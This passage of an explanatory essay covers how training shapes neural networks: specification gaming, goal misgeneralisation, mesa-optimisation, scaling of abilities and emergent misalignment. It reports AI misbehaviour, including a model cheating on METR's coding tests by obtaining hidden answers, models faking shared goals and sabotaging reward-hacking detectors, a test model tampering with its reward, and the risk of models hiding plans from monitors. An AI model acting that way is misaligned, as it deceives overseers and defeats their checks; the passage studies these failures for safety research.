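Local rules determine what each part does with the information it has. It is difficult to work backwards from the desired overall behaviour to the rules that produce it. Dittrich and Kreyssig list several ways to do this, including mathematical derivation, copying solutions from nature, experiment and artificial evolution. In one of their examples, a population of numbers copies itself with small random changes and forms clusters, and the user wants to choose how many clusters form. Deriving the answer is difficult, so they ran simulations with different population sizes, plotted the average number of clusters for each, and used the graph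 to find the population size for a desired number of clusters. The user can then control the number of clusters without a theory of why the method works, but it is not guaranteed to work outside the range of the experiments.

Local control can be more accurate than central control but take more operations. In another of their simulations, the task was to keep a set number of molecules on a grid. Local rules held the number close to the target. A central controller needed far fewer operations, but it overshot and oscillated, probably because molecules took time to spread from where it added them.

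Boundary conditions, which include the starting state and what enters the system from outside, can matter as much as the rules. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, only some starting patterns produce "gliders", shapes that travel across the grid. For traffic lights, the most important boundary condition is the number of cars arriving.

An invariant is a condition that remains true after every move. In the token ring, once the ring reaches a state in which exactly one machine may move, that condition holds until another fault occurs. SURTRAC's schedules vary constantly, but they always include a fixed yellow period and a period when all the lights are red. Engineers can enforce this kind of invariant directly, whatever pattern the traffic forms.

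Robustness and adaptability do not appear automatically when a designer removes central control. In *Engineering Emergence*, Stepney, Polack and Turner, of the University of York, call the idea that they will "more a recipe for anarchy than for emergence". They note that living things acquired these properties through millions of years of evolution. The researchers studied how to design tiny robots that would gather in a wound and form a clot. The designer would have to make the robots clot in the right place and show that they would do no harm elsewhere.

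They also explain why ordinary methods of proving software correct can fail for emergent behaviour. These methods link a description of the whole system to a description of its parts, which is hard when the two use different concepts. The rules of the Game of Life, for example, refer to stationary cells but not to moving gliders. The token ring avoids this problem because anyone can tell from the machines' values whether exactly one may move. Simulation is only a partial substitute for proof, since a result about simulated robots may not hold for real ones in a bloodstream.

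### When self-organisation is controllable

The token ring and Lämmer and Helbing's traffic lights are controllable because their component rules are known, their acceptable states can be defined, and the disturbances they face are bounded. The proof for the ring relies on the exact rule each machine follows, and it could not be stated without defining an acceptable state. Disturbances must be bounded because the ring never settles if faults keep arriving faster than it can recover, and no timing rule can keep queues finite when more cars arrive than the intersection can handle. If any of these conditions is missing, a system may still behave well in tests, but its designer cannot give this kind of guarantee.

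The first condition fails when the components are learned. Engineers can read every number inside a neural network and calculate its response to any input, but they usually have no short rule that describes its responses to all inputs. A proof like the one for the ring needs such a rule, and no general verification method can substitute for it. Further training also changes how the component behaves, whereas the faults Dijkstra considered change only the values and leave the rules intact.

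A system that learns can still meet the other two conditions. If a neural network controlled a traffic light, an acceptable state could still be defined as one with short queues, and traffic could still stay within the road's capacity. But designers often use learning because they cannot write down what they want. Nobody has a complete definition of a helpful answer, for example. Where people use the system determines whether disturbances are bounded, and a program that answers anyone on the internet will receive inputs that nobody planned for.

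Designers can recover part of the guarantee by putting a learned component inside a system whose rules they know. Organic computing does this when a controller learns which of several given rules to apply. In principle, a neural network could also replace the part of Lämmer and Helbing's system that minimises waiting time. The supervisor would still intervene when a queue grew too long, because it works regardless of how well the other rule performs. This would work only if the network could not interfere with the sensors or override the supervisor. It also relies on cars being easy to count. It is much less clear what a supervisor should measure in a group of language-model agents exchanging messages.

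## Training by optimisation and what the objective leaves open

The token ring and the traffic lights follow rules that somebody wrote. A neural network follows whatever procedure its parameters add up to, and training sets those parameters. Each parameter is a number that helps determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* explains training with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network takes in an image of 28 by 28 pixels as 784 brightness values, and it has about 13,000 parameters. Training works as follows:

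1. The software gives every parameter a random value, so the network's first answers are nonsense.
2. It runs the network on example images and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the answers are from the correct ones.
3. It calculates the gradient, which consists of one slope for each parameter. The slope shows how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed the same.
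4. It moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the designer stops it.

Step 4 follows an update rule, which mlfz's *Optimizing with gradient descent* gives for a single parameter:

new value = old value − *h* × slope,

where *h* is the learning rate, a number the designer picks. Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and answers with *w* times its input. Its only training example has an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6. The loss is the square of the error, the learning rate is 0.05, and *w* happens to start at 1:

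| Step | *w* | Answer | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 | −5.76 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 0.75 | −3.46 |

The parameter approaches 3, where the loss is zero. With a learning rate of 0.3, every step would overshoot by more than the last, like the heating controller with a two-minute delay.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for its actions rather than from correct answers it can copy. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Companies usually train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, then use reinforcement learning with rewards based on people's ratings or automatic tests.

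The designer chooses the architecture (how many parts the network has and how they connect), the data, the objective, the learning rate and the stopping point. Much of this is trial and error. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare tells students to start with the simplest network they can think of and complicate it only if it isn't good enough. Nobody chooses the procedure that the finished network uses to get from an image to a digit. A designer who wants it to look for loops and strokes can't specify that directly, and can only change the setup and train again.

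### Selecting on an imperfect score

Because an objective only stands in for design intent, a search that favours high scores also favours errors in the measurement. Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus noise. The two are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same variance. A candidate that scores 4 then has an expected true value of only 2. The two quantities behave identically, so on average each of them contributes half of any total. More generally,

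expected true value = score × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of noise).

If the noise has three times the variance of the true value, the candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of 1.

Searching through more candidates still helps in this model. A candidate that scores 8 has an expected true value of only 4, but that is better than 2. When a few errors are very large, however, searching past a certain point makes the result worse. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is worthless but outscores all the ordinary ones because of a fault in the scoring. A search has about a 1 per cent chance of selecting one of these from 10 candidates and a 63 per cent chance from 1,000, and it will almost certainly select one from 10,000.

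Gradient descent, the procedure in the numbered steps, has the same weakness whenever it can reach a change that exploits an error. It does not compare separate candidates, but it still responds only to the score.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not want. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a well-known case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets reappear and circled there to hit them repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it scored more than it could have by racing normally.

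The reward for a language model can have similar faults. If people rate its answers, the model is trained to win their approval, which only partly overlaps with helping them. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), attributes recent models' flattery of users partly to training that often rewarded it.

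A test in June 2026 shows how far this behaviour can distort measurement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The model did so at a higher rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software, sometimes by obtaining hidden information about the tests or the expected answers. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

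| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

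The evaluation shows what the finished model does, but not why. Training may have rewarded the model for passing automatic tests, including some it could pass without doing the work, but METR's results do not establish this. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

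METR found it reassuring that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents, which OpenAI shared. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. It credits OpenAI with not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such training would add another imperfect score, because a model penalised for writing down plans to cheat might learn to cheat without writing them down. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

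### Goal misgeneralisation

Fixing the objective does not remove every problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained programs on CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

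After training, the program reached the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the player could reach. The program generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned something close to "go right" instead of "get the coin". Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the program kept its skills in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal.

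A success rate alone can hide the problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline. The baseline's rate was this high because a player running right often hits the coin by accident. The small difference between the two may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

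Langosco and colleagues tested whether the wall was another possible goal by making it permeable. The program ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and didn't clearly change when the coin was in view. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, neither of which was in the objective.

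This can happen even with a correct objective because training scores only the situations that occur in training. On every training level, "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. We can show the same problem by adding a second parameter, *b*, to the one-parameter model, so that the answer is *w* times the input plus *b*. Many pairs of values then give exactly 6 for an input of 2. If both parameters start at 0, gradient descent ends at *w* = 2.4 and *b* = 1.2. If they start at −1 and 3, it ends at 1 and 4. The loss is zero in both cases, but for an input of 10 the answers are 25.2 and 14. If the designer wanted three times the input, both answers are wrong, and the designer could not tell this from the training run.

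*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes specification gaming to wrong feedback, and goal misgeneralisation to feedback that is right but compatible with several goals. The CoastRunners program, an example of specification gaming, kept scoring well, whereas the CoinRun program, an example of goal misgeneralisation, scored badly once the coin moved.

A program can learn the wrong goal even when its training data contains enough information to distinguish that goal from the intended one. Shah and colleagues trained a program to collect apples while monsters chased it, and let it pick up shields for protection. It earned reward for apples and never for shields. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so shields were useful throughout. In test episodes of 200 steps, the program often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting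 shields, so it collected fewer apples. A program trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not make this mistake.

Language models also provide some weaker evidence. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. When the sum had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it still asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question". Shah and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training included few harmful requests, so that being informative had always been right. However, OpenAI had told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness first, so they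 may have rewarded advice of this kind, in which case the feedback was at fault.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is similarly ambiguous. If the model could pass some tests in training by cheating, the reward was faulty. If it could not, passing the tests required doing the work during training, and passing without doing the work became possible only later. An outsider cannot tell which happened, and the first problem would need better tests while the second would need more varied tasks.

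In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the program seek it far more often. But it is hard to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that books restaurants for a woman's meetings with friends, and learns to arrange restaurant meals rather than whatever she prefers. The error becomes apparent only when a pandemic starts and she wants video calls. A designer could train several models and ask a person to decide whenever the models disagree, but a system that waits for all of them to agree may rarely act.

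These experiments do not show how often goal misgeneralisation happens in ordinary use. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. One example not designed for that purpose was a program that learned to reach places in the right order by following an expert. When researchers replaced the expert with a guide that always went the wrong way, the program kept following and did far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though it could observe the penalties.

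### Mesa-optimisation

The CoinRun program may contain only a tendency to move right. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a more troubling possibility, that training produces a system which itself searches for ways to meet a goal, called a mesa-optimiser. Engineers write the search in an ordinary chess program and define what counts as winning, whereas training would produce the search in a mesa-optimiser, and the goal of that search might differ from the training objective.

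A system that searches can find new ways to reach the wrong goal when its circumstances change. Shah and colleagues compare two highly capable models, one that does what its designers intended and one that pursues a different goal but can predict that its designers may shut it down if it misbehaves. Both behave identically in training, so the designers cannot tell from the scores which one they have.

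Hubinger and colleagues described their own work on mesa-optimisation as "still only speculative". Goal misgeneralisation is not evidence for the hypothesis, since it can occur without any search, and Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. There is some evidence that networks can learn to look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that a network represented later moves internally and used them to choose its next move. But a designer would want a chess network to plan ahead, and its doing so does not show that it has a goal of its own. Many recent language models also compare plans in their written reasoning, as their designers intended. None of these results shows whether any of these models has a stable, unintended goal that such planning serves.

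The goals of mesa-optimisers are a concern only if training often produces such systems. If it does, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that preventing them may be better than trying to give them the right goals, because a system that doesn't optimise may not pursue a flawed goal to the same extremes.

### Whether full access gives control

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that designers have powers over a neural network that no parent has over a child or breeder over an animal. They can read and change every parameter, choose everything the network experiences in training, and repeat the training with different data. Belrose and Pope also think gradient descent would tend to remove a secret plan, because the parameters involved could improve the score instead. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes reports that they put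 the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent, and says he is much more pessimistic.

In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares objected that there is a huge gap between having a network's parameters and understanding what happens inside it. Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the argument, which was that the training procedure can use the parameters whether or not people understand them.

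Pope is right on this narrower point. A parent can praise a child but cannot calculate how each connection in the child's brain contributed to a mistake and then adjust them all. Gradient descent does this for a network's connections at every training step, so the designer always has a direction for the next correction.

However, that direction is correct only for the loss on the training data. In CoinRun the researchers had access to every parameter, chose every level and set the correct reward, but the gradient still did not favour the coin over the right-hand end. The argument about secret plans has the same limitation. Gradient descent removes a tendency if removing it would improve the score, but running right did not lower the program's score in training, and neither would a plan to misbehave only after training ended.

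CoinRun also supports Belrose and Pope, because the researchers could retrain the program with a few altered levels, and this largely fixed it. No breeder can raise the same animal again from birth with one thing changed. But the researchers knew what to alter because they had deliberately built the problem into the levels. Designers of large language models choose the data in bulk and cannot read it all, and even narrow training can cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. OpenAI had all the advantages on Belrose and Pope's list when it trained GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way.

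Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI is "grown, not crafted". In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, they argue that engineers write and understand the program that adjusts an AI's parameters but know very little about the AI that results. In *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, they contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, whose builders could have said exactly what every number in it meant. They guess that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has made between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the progress it needs.

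They also describe one of its successes. In 2024 many language models claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, recorded which internal values became unusually large when a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, made this mistake. Some of those values had also been large for text about dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the values linked to dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. The demonstration supports Belrose and Pope's claim that people can edit a network from the inside, but it also shows how much work it takes to find what to edit.

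Designers can correct behaviour they do not understand if they notice it in time, so the lack of understanding does not settle whether people can control these systems. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need the further claim that corrections which work on today's models will fail on much more capable ones. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares argued that small deviations in training can become very large once an AI is smarter. His analogy was human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. Belrose and Pope reject the analogy because evolution had no access to individual parameters and nobody supervised the result. The CoinRun experiments show that a deviation can be invisible in training, but they do not show that deviations grow with capability. Shah and colleagues listed the effect of scale among the questions that still needed research.

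A better reason to expect trouble with more capable systems is that people have to judge their work. A rating is a useful objective only if the person giving it can tell good work from bad, and the ability to adjust every parameter does not help a designer who cannot recognise a bad answer. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote for OpenAI in 2023 that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. MIRI is Yudkowsky and Soares's own organisation, but the admission came from a developer.

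One response is to judge both a network's answers and how it reaches them. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the method, proposes using interpretability tools during training to shape what a model learns from each example. It concedes that many attempts of this kind fail because they work against gradient descent. Even if the method succeeds, the tools' readings become part of the objective, and Shah and colleagues warn that training may then produce a model that makes those readings misleading too.

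## Abilities and dispositions that training produces unplanned

Designers can forecast the loss of a large model better than anything else about it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes to predict the next word and measured their average loss on text held back from training. As long as data and training time did not run short, the loss followed a simple formula:

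loss = (*c* / *N*)<sup>0.076</sup>,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and having a thousand times as many multiplies it by about 0.59. Similar scaling laws hold for the amount of data and the amount of computation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how engineers fitted such a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

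The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor measure of any particular ability. The loss on a single word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. Suppose an ability matters for one word in 10,000, and a larger model gives those words a probability of 90 per cent instead of 10. The loss on those words falls by about 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0002. A designer watching the average would not notice the change, even though the model now usually gets those words right.

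OpenAI also tried to forecast abilities directly. It predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, and was mostly right. It left out the 15 hardest problems, and it noted that very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. It was less successful with Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had got worse at this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

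### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. They called these abilities emergent, using the word more narrowly than De Wolf and Holvoet to refer to a model's size and not to its parts. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did not improve until they reached 68 billion.

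The developers of GPT-3 misjudged one of these abilities. Their largest model did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and they suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance because it was larger, without the changes they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Many tests give credit only if every part of an answer is right. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of success is then the accuracy per step raised to the power of 20:

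| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Tasks completed without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 17 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 35.8% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 81.8% |

If a task has 20 steps that must all be correct, and errors are independent, raising a model's accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the average number of correct steps from 16 to 19, but the success rate from about 1 to 36 per cent. A test with only 50 such tasks would more often than not record no successes for a model with 0.80 accuracy, so the ability would seem to be missing.

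Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

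However, some jumps remain under finer scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured how models performed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, at different points in their training. The probability that the models gave to the correct option can change gradually, but it stayed flat until their loss fell below a certain level.

Chance also affects which abilities a model learns. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a model with half a billion parameters, gave each copy different random values in the last layers, and trained them all on the same mixture of news and exam questions. The copies split into two groups. One scored near zero on MMLU because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other did at least about as well as guessing. The split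 remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. With 1.5 billion parameters, every copy was in the better group. On this account, size gradually changes the probability that a model learns an ability, though any single model either learns it or does not.

Developers usually train one model of each size, so their small trial run may lack an ability that an identical run with different random values would have acquired. Zhao and colleagues worked with small models and partly retrained ones, because repeating a large training run many times would cost too much. Nobody therefore knows how much the largest models' abilities depend on chance.

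The scoring explanation probably accounts for many of the published jumps, but it is of limited help to designers. They can use a smooth curve to see an ability coming only if they are already measuring the separate steps of the right task. People who rely on an ability, or fear it, usually care whether the model can complete the whole task.

### Forecasting abilities in 2025 and 2026

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 (39 per cent). On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in method also affected the trend. Performance on one test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options.

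*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a particular difficulty in forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models place on wrong options. A model that gives the right option 40 per cent will choose wrongly if another option gets 45, while a model that gives it only 30 per cent will choose correctly if no other option gets more than 25. To forecast the score, a researcher therefore has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

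Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. In models of up to 17 billion parameters, they found that a simple formula linked the training budget to accuracy on several popular tests, provided the amount of text per parameter stayed the same. Commercial models are less uniform. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which models trained with similar amounts of computation differed widely, because later stages of training often bring out latent abilities.

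The best recent results come from a method that helps small models with tests they would otherwise fail completely. If every small model scores zero, there is no trend to extend to larger models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and more help had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers fitted one formula relating accuracy to both model size and the amount of help, then used it to calculate how a large model would do with no help.

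Across several model families and three tests, the median forecast error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, the largest model used at least a thousand times as much computation as the models behind the forecast. It solved 25.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. The forecast was within 3 points of that score, while an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low.

This weakens the claim that sudden abilities are unpredictable, at least for mathematics and exam questions. But the hints have to come from worked solutions or a stronger model, so somebody must already have thought of the ability and written a test for it. Wei and colleagues pointed out that people probably do not know all the tasks language models can perform.

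### Emergent misalignment

Training can also give a model dispositions that nobody planned. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, including some that called for AI to enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

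*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, since secretly giving a beginner dangerous code suggests malice, while supplying it for a security class does not.

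This result resembles the one in CoinRun, where going right and getting the coin earned the same reward. The fine-tuning examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", but only the second affects answers about other subjects. Betley and colleagues' model learned the second only partly, since most of its answers to the selected questions were still harmless.

Later studies looked inside the models for something corresponding to a malicious character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's internal values that were present before fine-tuning and shared by four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. These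 interventions are much better evidence that the directions cause misaligned behaviour than a correlation would be.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where such features come from. They searched a million web documents from a collection used for training and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. So the malicious character may come from ordinary human writing, while the format of the fine-tuning examples helps determine whether the assistant adopts it.

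Researchers disagree about how surprising this is. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises the search for persona features as narrow and dependent on subjective definitions, and asks whether the generalisation looks "emergent" at all from the original model's perspective. There is some evidence that the effect is foreseeable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that misalignment varied a lot between questions, and that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer could use this to decide which questions to test, but would first have to suspect that fine-tuning on code might affect the answers.

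### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Betley and colleagues deliberately chose bad examples. A developer could produce a similar result by accident if training rewarded reward hacking, which is specification gaming by a system that learns from rewards. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this possibility in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible, taken from Anthropic's training programme.

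The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave on other tests in ways nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with users who had harmful aims and sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of trials. Further safety training with ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, which tests of conversation alone would have missed.

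The researchers had made cheating easier to learn by describing it to the model, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in normal training. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a later, large model called Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic trained on many tasks from its own training programme that allowed reward hacking. Anthropic considers it a plausible stand-in for what a normal training run might produce without serious efforts to prevent cheating. In simulated tests, the model attacked computer systems to obtain the answers to its tasks, showed willingness to tamper with its own reward, and gave advice on weapons.

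Hacker-Opus is evidence that faulty rewards can do more damage than the cheating itself. It is weaker evidence about models on sale, because Anthropic deliberately left the faults in place. Still, a developer trying to remove such faults has to find them among many training tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's record of cheating suggests that some developers miss some of them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

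Inspecting the training data does not always reveal a problem. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Misalignment passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations.

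The effect generally fails when the two models start from different parameters. For example, a Qwen model trained on numbers written by a version of GPT-4.1 did not acquire that version's preferences. The effect also fails when the second model reads the numbers in its prompt instead of training on them. The numbers therefore do not seem to contain a hidden message that any reader could decode.

The two-parameter model that illustrated goal misgeneralisation, *w* times the input plus *b*, also shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher is the version that started with both parameters at 0 and ended at *w* = 2.4 and *b* = 1.2. A student then learns to copy the teacher, but only for an input of 0, where the teacher's answer is 1.2. This changes the student's *b* to 1.2 and leaves its *w* alone. The training never includes an input of 2, yet it changes the student's answer there:

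| Student's starting values | Answer to 2 before copying | Answer to 2 after copying |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0, *b* = 0 (same as the teacher) | 0 | 1.2 |
| *w* = −1, *b* = 3 | 1 | −0.8 |

The student that starts from the same place as the teacher moves part of the way towards 6, and the other moves away. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if a student shares the teacher's starting parameters, a single small step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, cannot make the student worse at what the teacher learned.

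Developers often train models on text written by another model, called the teacher. When both models have the same origin, filtering the text for bad content is not enough to stop the teacher's unwanted traits from passing to the new model. Using a teacher from a different family prevents traits from passing in this way, but a developer who does not know that the teacher has an unwanted trait would have little reason to switch.

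### Repairing what training has produced

Several of these dispositions have proved repairable. In inoculation prompting, which applies the same idea as Betley and colleagues' educational examples, the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in the current task. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model trained this way still learned to cheat but no longer generalised to wider misbehaviour, presumably because cheating with permission did not imply a bad character. Inoculation therefore limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not correct the reward. The same researchers also got good results by preventing the cheating and by making the safety training more varied.

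Another remedy is steering, in which engineers raise or lower particular internal values while the model runs. Vetter and colleagues used it to bring misaligned models' rate of misaligned answers nearly back to its original level. The same technique made aligned models misbehave, at rates of up to 62 per cent. Removing a disposition permanently may be harder. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking the persona directions during fine-tuning worked, but editing the model's parameters afterwards left the disposition in place.

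The broadest evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and making up facts. For each failure:

1. Agents surveyed existing research, and five others each proposed a method and wrote the code for it.
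2. A monitoring program checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
3. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests of the failure, and rejected it if the model had become significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

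The score was a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by improving on just one. This mattered because methods developed against a single test did not generalise.

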